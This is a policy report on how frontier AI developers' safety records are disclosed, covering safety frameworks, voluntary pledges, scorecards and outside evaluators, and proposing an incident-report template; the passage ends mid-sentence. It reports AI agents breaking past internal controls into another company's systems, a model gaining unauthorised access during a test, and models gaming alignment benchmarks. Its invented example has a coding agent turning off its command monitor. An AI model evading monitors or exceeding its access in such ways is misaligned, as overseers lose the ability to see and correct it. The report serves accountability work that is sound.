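# Independent disclosure of frontier AI developers' safety records

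## Who holds a frontier developer's safety record

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawmakers define the term by the computing power used in training and sometimes by revenue. California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the evidence about how safe these models are is in test results, logs and internal reports that the developers own.

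A developer's safety record is everything the company has promised, tested, found and fixed on safety, along with any safety incidents it has had, whether or not it published any of this. A disclosure body is an organisation outside the company that gathers and publishes parts of this record. Some disclosure bodies read only what the developer has put on its website, while others see internal documents on terms the developer has agreed to.

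The subject became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI said that AI agents had got past its internal controls and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CNA's September 2026 explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, says that no general rule in the United States requires developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet done concrete harm.

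### The five parts of the record

A developer's promises are the easiest part of its safety record to find, because it states publicly which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a test comes out badly.

Test results include measurements of what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or help a novice make a biological weapon, and of how well its safeguards work. Developers publish much of this, but they choose what to include and how to summarise it.

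Incidents are events in which an AI system or its safeguards failed and caused harm, or could have. Those that could have caused harm but didn't are the hardest to count, because people outside the company may never notice them.

Staff concerns are the warnings that employees raise and what the company did about them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lets staff anonymously report suspected breaches of its safety policy and updates its board on these reports every quarter. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if a report proves sound and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board and "may provide public notice", so management decides whether outsiders hear of it.

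The best evidence of compliance, meaning whether the developer kept its own rules and the law, also often comes from the company. In October 2024, Anthropic listed places where it had fallen short of the first version of its policy, and the list appears on its policy history page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. An outsider could hardly have found any of this without being told. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether developers follow their own policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' policies and found many commitments too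 vaguely worded for a reader to determine whether the company had kept them.

### The documents and who writes them

Three kinds of document carry most of what the public can read, and the developer's own people write all of them.

A developer sets out its safety promises in a safety framework. The framework names the severe risks the developer tests for, usually sets a threshold for each, and describes what the developer will do when a model reaches one. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions under which the company would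 halt development of a model. The frameworks also differ in the risks they emphasize. Cohere's, for example, deals more with malware and discriminatory outputs than with catastrophes.

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to report the tests it ran, their results, and the safeguards it applied. The card describes that one model as it was at release, and a model that is never released may never get one.

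The risk report is a newer document in which a developer explains how much danger it believes its models pose at a given time and why it considers that danger acceptable. Anthropic has committed to producing one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. The company's specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then approve it. If the argument relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. These are real internal checks, but everyone who votes on the report is part of the company's own governance.

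No regular document covers only incidents or staff concerns. A developer may mention an incident in a system card, a risk report or a blog post, or may not mention it at all.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Two sets of voluntary pledges made publication of these documents an expectation, and both left the publishing to the companies.

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed on eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple the following July. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to publish a report with each significant new model that is more powerful than any then available. The report should cover the company's safety tests, the model's important limitations and the results of deliberate attempts to make the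 model misbehave. The company should include tests for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and it decides what is responsible.

The other commitments covered areas such as security and information sharing, and the administration set up no way to check whether companies kept any of the eight. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall but 17% for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, where eleven companies scored zero.

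That zero means the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its word. A company that guards its weights very well but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them unguarded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. The study measures disclosure far better than conduct, a limitation of every study of this kind.

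The second pledge came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and four more joined later. They also promised to be open about how they implement the framework, but the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets a company withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company should then share the details with "trusted actors" such as its home government. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks and their adherence to the framework.

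The twenty signatories of the Seoul pledge committed to publishing frameworks, which anyone can count, but the pledge set no penalty for failing to do so. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not published one by November 2025. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two had published something else. IBM had released a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

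### Why outsiders cannot see the rest

Outsiders can probe a model once it is on sale, but not during internal deployment, when a developer uses it inside the company, often before any release. The model can already be dangerous at that stage. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may act against its instructions while it has access to the company's systems. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers owe the public some assurance about these models too, though not every detail. Anthropic now says it will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating AI research, than the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. This commitment goes beyond the Seoul pledge, but the 30 days start only when the company makes that determination.

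Trade secrets account for a second large gap. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, reviewed the information a developer could share before it starts training a model. Companies may regard the dates of the run, the computing power and the make-up of the training data as commercially sensitive, since a rival could use them to work out release plans and costs. That worry is often fair. Belfield also mentions critics' allegation that companies withhold details of training data because disclosure would reveal copyrighted material and give evidence to litigants. When those details are missing, outside readers can't tell which reason applies.

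Security is the strongest reason to keep parts of a safety record private. A full account of how a company protects its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them, and a precise account of how a model could help make a weapon may itself be dangerous. In the White House pledge, the companies committed to treating unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which requires some secrecy.

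A developer may also have signed a confidentiality agreement with a customer, a supplier or a government, so that it can't release the information without the other party's consent. Anthropic lists contracts among its grounds for removing material from a risk report, along with legal limits, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It says it will mark each removal and try to give a short reason, but warns that the reason will often be very general. Anthropic published its first risk report under the current policy in February 2026, and one entry on the contents page reads only "Appendix redacted".

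### Telling the public, a regulator or an evaluator

"Disclosure" can mean telling any of three audiences, and a developer can be open with one while telling the others almost nothing. In Belfield's example, a company could tell the public whether it considers its security good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government which level it has reached on a five-step scale and how it maintains that level.

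Anyone can check, compare and dispute what a developer tells the public about its safety record. Competitors and attackers also read it, so the public version tends to be the least detailed.

A regulator can get more information and can sometimes punish a false answer. The public may still learn nothing, because much of what a regulator receives is in confidential filings, which the law requires a developer to give to an authority but not to the public. Under California's SB 53, developers submit summaries of the risks of internal deployment to a state office as confidential filings.

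An evaluator under agreement is somewhere in between. The developer lets an outside organisation see private material, and the evaluator publishes its conclusions but keeps the material secret. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which reviews part of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluators had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers cannot see any of that, but the evaluator can give them a redaction statement, which notes what the developer removed and whether it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the dangers of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions, except in places the report marks. The reader has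 to take METR's word for this, which is still better than taking the developer's. But a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to take part.

### The bodies at work

Scorekeepers grade developers against fixed criteria, working mainly from published documents, and publish the results as a scorecard. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute runs the best-known scorecard. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes the verdict that companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth". SaferAI, the organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria.

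External evaluators test a developer's models or examine its practices, usually with access that the developer grants. METR, the most frequent example, sometimes judges companies by their safety frameworks, a kind of document it helped invent.

Incident registries collect reports of AI failures in a common format so that others can look for patterns. They depend on someone outside the developer noticing a failure or someone inside reporting it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends such reporting systems on the grounds that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure.

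Whistleblower organisations advise insiders who want to report danger or wrongdoing and help them reach a regulator, a legislator or the press. These organisations receive material the developer did not choose to release, which may be one person's partial view of a large company.

Public authorities can require developers to provide information. California assigns this role to its Office of Emergency Services. New York has created an office called DIGIT to oversee large developers under a law that takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An authority is a disclosure body only to the extent that it publishes what it learns, which it often may not do.

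The table shows what each body can see. How much of that it can pass on is a separate matter.

| Body | Promises | Test results | Incidents | Staff concerns | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorekeepers | Published | Published | Published | Published reporting policies | Where documents reveal it |
| External evaluators | Published | Own tests; internal results the developer shares | If the developer shares them | If the developer allows it | If the agreement covers it |
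| Incident registries | No | No | Noticed outside or reported | No | No |
| Whistleblower organisations | Published | If an insider brings them | If an insider brings them | From those who come forward | If an insider brings evidence |
| Public authorities | Published | Summaries the law requires | Those the law makes reportable | Reports made to the authority | With legal duties |

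## What a published safety record should contain

### Why silence should count against a developer

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers who cannot lie will disclose the quality of their goods even if no law requires it. Buyers will suspect that a seller who says nothing about quality is selling low-quality goods, so any seller whose goods are better than the worst has a reason to disclose their quality.

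Suppose three frontier developers have true safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Customers know the three scores but not which developer has which, and they value each developer at its expected score. If nobody discloses, they expect 60 from each, the average. The safest developer gains 30 points by proving its 90, so it does. Customers now expect 45 from each of the other two, and the second developer gains 15 points by proving its 60. Customers can then work out that the third developer's score is 30, so it gains nothing by either disclosing or hiding it.

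Now suppose a developer that discloses loses the equivalent of 20 points through staff time, legal exposure or secrets that rivals pick up. The first developer still discloses, because it gains 30 points over the average of 60. The second would gain only 15 points over the remaining two developers' average of 45, so it stays silent. Customers keep valuing both silent developers at 45, which is unfair to the second, whose true score is 60, and benefits the third, whose true score is 30.

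The costly case has two stable outcomes with the same scores and the same cost, depending on what customers take silence to mean. If customers had come to expect a middling developer to publish, they would take silence to mean a score of 30. The second developer would then do better by disclosing, since 60 less the cost of 20 is 40. A pledge or a standard list of questions might therefore change behaviour even if nobody enforces it, provided it changes what people expect.

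### Whether the argument holds for AI

The argument holds only if customers can check a claim or punish a false one, know that the developer has the information, treat silence as bad news, and agree on what counts as safer. None of these conditions is met well for frontier AI.

The weakest point of current safety disclosure is checking developers' claims. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as intended, but she points out that training may have taught the models to game them. She also thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to support the auditing people are discussing. Apollo Research, which tests models for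 signs that they covertly work against their developers, offers a partial answer in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which makes it the evaluators' job to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. Developers would first have to write claims specific enough to be tested in this way.

Outsiders also can't infer anything from a developer's silence if they don't know there is something to disclose. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. This happened in January, according to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026). For eight months nobody outside the company could have faulted it for staying silent, and the company itself may not have known about the access for much of that time.

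Even when readers know that a developer is withholding evidence, they don't reliably assume the worst. Some keep roughly the views they already had. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was moving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that the report was "missing too much" to settle the matter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had expected the result, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he describes making only minor changes to his views.

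Different audiences want different news from a developer. Reporting a sharp rise in a model's hacking ability, for example, may alarm a regulator and please an investor. There is therefore little reason to expect market pressure to make developers publish their whole safety record. A fixed list of questions helps at least partly, because readers can see which ones a developer has left blank.

### What the proposals ask for

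Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed an early list of what developers should report in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They noted that existing databases of AI failures covered tangible harm from released systems but left out near misses, weaknesses and anticipated risks. They divided the information into three groups by who should receive it.

Only governments would receive information about development and deployment, which covers current and upcoming training runs, the data and computing power behind them, and the uses the developer expects. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and harms, including safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incident records that give the causes, the people or organisations involved and the response. The same recipients would receive information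 about safeguards and internal risk management, including occasions when the developer's procedures failed or staff didn't follow them.

Developers would receive rivals' safety lessons only if they also contributed. Two of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the scheme gives weight to commercial secrecy. It also excludes the general public, who would learn about an incident only if a recipient chose to publish it.

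*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers any model that does work shaping the developer's own research or systems, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can use the same model. Leaving out released models would miss much of the danger, since they may have far more freedom inside the company than outside it.

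Their list has fifteen questions on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They pick out four that they think would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to the company:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
- what safeguards apply to the internal models;
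- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last of the four questions is the most useful because its answer is a number that can get worse from one report to the next. A developer can answer the question about safeguards with the same paragraph every time. Charnock and colleagues also consider reporting the number of defects reviewers find. This would reveal more, but they suggest it may belong in private summaries to regulators.

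Under one proposal, a developer would issue a new report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changes significantly. The report would preferably be a separate document rather than a chapter in a system card, because internal work continues between releases. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy is broader and less specific. Bommasani and colleagues name four subjects on which the public has too little information: how developers acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of their models once people use them. They take a "trust but verify" approach, combining published information with legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. A template built only around catastrophic risk would miss data acquisition and the effects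 of use, which also get little attention in the work on internal deployment.

METR has asked what an outsider would need to see, and has published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. In October 2026 it also described how to work out the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators would ideally have about the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying the same question. A questionnaire can't replace this access because it covers only what somebody thought to ask.

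The most far-reaching proposal would make AI research almost fully open instead of listing what developers must publish. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an arms-control agreement between the United States and China that would let anyone see roughly what any AI researcher can see and run the same experiments. Cotra likes the idea partly because, in her experience, evaluators now have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. Her complaint is also relevant to more modest schemes, which differ in whether the developer must justify each removal or the evaluator must justify each disclosure. Developers will probably remove less if they have to justify each removal.

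### A template and an invented incident

A workable entry in a safety record can combine these proposals. Kolt and colleagues supply the core of an incident report: what happened, why, and what the company did about it. Charnock and colleagues add coverage of internal models and the split between a public summary and private detail. The fields on checking and withholding follow the notes METR attaches to its reviews.

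The incident in the table is invented. A developer called Northmoor uses an unreleased model as a coding agent. Told to make some tests run faster, the agent edits a settings file and turns off the monitor that records its commands. Four days later an engineer notices a gap in the logs.

| Field | Entry | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event or model | On 9 March an unreleased coding agent turned off its monitor and worked unrecorded for 11 hours | Public | Readers need it to follow the rest, and it reveals no method |
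| Event or model: technical background | The model's design and the project it was working on | Withheld | Trade secret with little bearing on the failure |
| Date found | 13 March | Public | Shows how long the company took to notice |
| Date disclosed | To the authority on 20 March, to the public on 11 June | Public | Shows how long the company took to tell each audience |
| Severity | Near miss: no known harm, but the agent had access to training code | Public | Allows comparison with other incidents |
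| Cause: outline | The agent had permission to edit the monitor's settings | Public | Other developers can look for the same fault |
| Cause: exact method | The edits that turned the monitor off | Authority only | Other companies use the same monitoring software |
| Cause: people | Names of the staff who set the permission | Withheld | Privacy, and to keep staff willing to report mistakes |
| Evidence: summary | The agent changed 212 files, none of them training code; network records show no data leaving | Public | Supports the severity grade |
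| Evidence: full records | File histories and network records | Authority only | They map the company's internal systems |
| Remedy | The monitor now runs on a separate machine; 40 attempts to turn it off failed | Public | The fix was in place before publication |
| Who checked it | Two outside researchers, with five days on site and the full records but no access to the model; Northmoor had no veto | Public | Readers can judge how much weight the check deserves |
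| What was withheld | A list of the items above, with reasons, and the researchers' view that the exact method mattered to their judgement of the remedy | Public | Readers can see where they must rely on someone else's word |

The first field should include a third date, that of the incident itself. The January event at Anthropic shows that an incident can happen long before anyone finds or reports it. Without this date, Northmoor could report that it told the authority within a week and leave out the four days in which nobody noticed the incident.

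Severity is the easiest field to distort, because the developer grades its own incidents and "near miss" sounds better than "loss of monitoring". The outside researchers should give their own grade, and the entry should show both if they differ. The statement that no data left the company is only as reliable as the network records, so someone outside Northmoor has to see them.

The note at the head of METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is a good model for the field on checking. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that their review was fairly lightweight. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, that it redacted nothing, and that its comments changed no conclusion. This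 note is much more useful than a bare "reviewed by METR", even though it makes the review look weaker.

The last field depends on what the developer may remove. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) describes newer terms under which Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of material, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research are looser. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", which could cover almost anything in the table.

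### Objections and replies

Publishing a safety record could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues accept that describing specific safeguards carries this risk, since a description of a monitor also shows how to avoid it. They point out that a misaligned model could use this information just as a human could. They see much less danger in describing how a developer trains a model to behave, because this generally doesn't expose a particular weakness.

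The usual way to limit the risk of publishing sensitive details is to delay them, which works well for faults that a company can fix. Northmoor waits until the new monitor has passed its tests, when the published outline is of little use to an attacker. Delay doesn't help with a danger that can't be fixed, such as a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more harmful. In such cases, the details must stay with a small group indefinitely, and the public record can include only the conclusion and the names of those who checked it.

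Sharing sensitive detail only with an authority or evaluator still creates another place from which someone can steal it. Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities a government recipient needs. Evaluators are targets too. METR's *Updates* page reports two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a reason to send each recipient only what it needs, but a poor reason to send nothing, because outsiders also find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

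The second objection, that rivals will copy what a developer discloses, is weak for most incidents. Kolt and colleagues propose that an incident report describe the hazardous use and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Northmoor's entry shows that a reader doesn't need those details.

The objection is much stronger when the secret is also the safety evidence. The clearest example is Anthropic's redactions in the November report on AI-assisted research. According to Mother Jones, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the redacted material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own AI research. That is plausible, and if true, it is also a safety reason for withholding the material, since one worry is that rivals will move faster. But the material bore directly on how fast AI was improving itself, which is what the public most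 needed to know.

Publishing aggregate figures could avoid some of these problems. For example, a developer could publish an index of how its computing power is shifting towards internal research without giving the number of chips. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing such summaries and giving the details to regulators or to evaluators under confidentiality agreements. They concede that even a summary might push competitors to speed up. Readers also have to trust whoever calculated the aggregate. METR published its headline estimate of a twofold speed-up with a range of about 1.3 to 3, but outsiders could not test the reasoning behind it.

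The most awkward objection to disclosure is that staff will stop writing things down, or stop looking. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that managers who must publish the findings of internal reviews may prefer not to look too closely. Neither paper measures how often this happens, but the incentive is clear enough, and later checks could not recover findings that were never made or written down.

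Both papers suggest ways to make candour less risky for developers. Kolt and colleagues would remove developers' names from some reports before other companies and experts see them, and would protect companies from legal liability arising from what they report. Anonymity may not help much, as they partly admit, because the industry is so small that a reader can often guess the developer from the tests it ran. Confidentiality keeps a failure out of the newspapers, but the regulator still learns of it, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the regulator may find the company's practices inadequate.

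Legal protection looks more promising, provided it covers only what a company reports. A developer that had run the tests and filed the results would then be legally safer than one that had avoided testing. Fixed questions also help. If every developer has to state whether it tried to defeat its own monitors, one that never tried must admit it, leave a visible blank or lie in writing. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can count against them later. That is true only if someone eventually learns the truth, which for internal models usually requires an outside evaluator or an employee willing to talk.

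## Scorecards built from what developers publish

Outsiders have been asking AI developers fixed lists of questions since at least October 2023, when Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published its first Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford updated the index in May 2024, and the Future of Life Institute names it among the forerunners of its own. Stanford set out to measure how open companies are about their models. Later scorecards try to grade how safely companies behave, but they still rely mostly on documents the companies chose to publish. Most of the arguments about these scorecards come from that mismatch.

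### How a scorecard is made

Scorers begin by choosing criteria. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI took theirs from risk management in older, dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, knowing that young AI companies would score badly. The Future of Life Institute looked for practices where public evidence would show meaningful differences between companies. It has no indicator for how well a company guards its model weights, because companies rarely publish anything about it.

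Scorers choose which documents to count. Stelling and colleagues read only safety frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also used system cards and research papers, which could favour large companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute uses almost anything, including system cards, policies, testimony, other groups' benchmark results, and press investigations. The press investigations revealed practices that the companies had not disclosed.

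Some scorers also ask the companies directly. In a grading sheet for an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) entered "No public control plan found" for three developers under controls for models inside the company. It credited another developer for saying in its survey response that it had emergency controls, but noted that the developer had disclosed no formal plan. A company can thus get credit for a claim that nobody outside it has checked.

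The scorecards score and weight criteria very differently. Stelling and colleagues give each criterion one of seven marks between 0% and 100%, scoring "we may consider" lower than "we will". They weight the criteria by how important they judge them to be and count four broad dimensions equally. The Future of Life Institute instead has reviewers read the evidence, weight the indicators as they see fit, and give each company a letter grade per domain. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the domains.

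That last step can give more weight to indicators in domains that have fewer of them. The governance domain has four indicators and the information-sharing domain has ten, but each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade. If a reviewer weights indicators evenly within each domain, one governance indicator is worth about 4% of the overall grade and one information-sharing indicator less than 2%.

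SaferAI discloses more about its scoring than the Future of Life Institute does. Stelling and colleagues give a score, quotations and reasons for each of their 780 pairings of company and criterion, so readers can dispute each score. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the survey answers but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's B for governance came from reviewers who agreed or from a mix of high and low grades.

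### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The fourth edition of the index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Future of Life Institute emailed its 35-question survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, though not all of them graded every domain.

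| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
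| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The numbers follow the American grade scale, on which a C is 2.0 and a C+ is 2.3. Scores between two grades appear to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, though the institute's text gives it a C+ in one place. Small differences in letter grades deserve little attention, but the gap of almost 0.7 points between Google DeepMind and Meta is harder to attribute to chance.

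Every company got its lowest score, or tied for its lowest, on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. The top three companies scored higher than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers, but the reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at those three.

In risk assessment, the reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models they examined. Such a trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something harmful. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI was the only one to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it reported that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

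The institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use in this edition. The military-use indicator shows a weakness of letting reviewers choose the weights. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all reversed earlier bans on military work, but the reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic.

### The retreat from promises to pause

The central promise of early safety frameworks was that developers would hold back if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. Every policy METR studied in August 2024 used such thresholds, for instance on help with biological weapons.

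By summer 2026, the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model neared a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had set up a durable alternative.

The four companies retreated in different ways. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally and left a commitment to consider pausing that depends on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by arguing that it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Stelling and colleagues found no such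 clause in the second version. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a Meta model could fall below the threshold because a rival's model has the same ability.

Clauses like these link the companies' standards, so a company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline the others use to measure their own risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reasonably replies that a fixed threshold puts a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. A company that stops alone may achieve little, but if each one reserves the right to follow the least careful, outsiders can't predict what any of them will do.

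The idea also predates the 2026 retreat. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic already said it might lower its required safeguards if its own contribution to the risk was small because competitors lacked equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its change at length, which other companies often did not do. For example, Google DeepMind's second framework set one threshold at AI progress substantially faster ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020–2024, which an outsider could at least have tried to check. The third framework refers only to acceleration from "historical rates".

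As the written promises weakened, executives expressed more support for a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that every such offer depends on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. The offers don't specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

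Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the seven reviewers, goes further. In a comment on the Future of Life Institute's summary page, he says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The frameworks don't quite support that claim. In them, companies withdraw a promise to stop, which is bad in itself, but don't commit to going ahead with a release.

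### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

The framework study is narrower than the index and much more detailed. Stelling and colleagues assessed how well each published framework describes finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

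Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company had earned on each criterion into an imaginary framework, which scored 54%, higher than any company's own score. A company with a median framework could triple its score by copying the best of its competitors on each criterion. The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary framework scored 75% and the median was 20%. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored only 10% overall but 90% for giving its board or a risk committee the final decision.

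Companies outside the five leading developers had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. This could mean that the leaders have something to learn from smaller companies or, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, that ambitious promises are easy to make for a company whose models are unlikely to trigger them.

Almost all the frameworks shared other gaps. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the other three got no more than 10%. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control and zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk.

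The method credits a company for describing a process, regardless of the process's quality. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends what to do, earned 90% as an advisory committee. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group. Stelling and colleagues accounted for that under a separate criterion, where OpenAI got 50%, while the Future of Life Institute told the company to remove the override.

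### GuideLight and the missing containment plan

In August 2026 GuideLight AI Standards, which promotes safe practices in frontier AI, graded five American developers on how they would keep control of their own models. It assessed them against six practices from its own standard, using only public material. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), these practices include monitoring what models do inside the company, suspending models after a rise in flagged behaviour, and having independent outsiders check the arrangements.

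Another of the six is a plan for containing a model that the company catches trying to escape control. According to Inc. Russia, GuideLight expects the plan to state which access rights the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model, and when to shut it down completely.

OpenAI got the highest mark for containment, three out of five, though it had not published a formal plan for future incidents. It had halted work, including internal development and training, several times after safety incidents and had described what had to happen before the work restarted. Steven Adler, GuideLight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, linked the company's improved mark to what it disclosed after the Hugging Face break-in. Rewarding candour seems right, but it also means that a company can earn marks from an incident that a luckier or more careful company never had.

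Anthropic got a three for each of the other five practices and a zero for containment:

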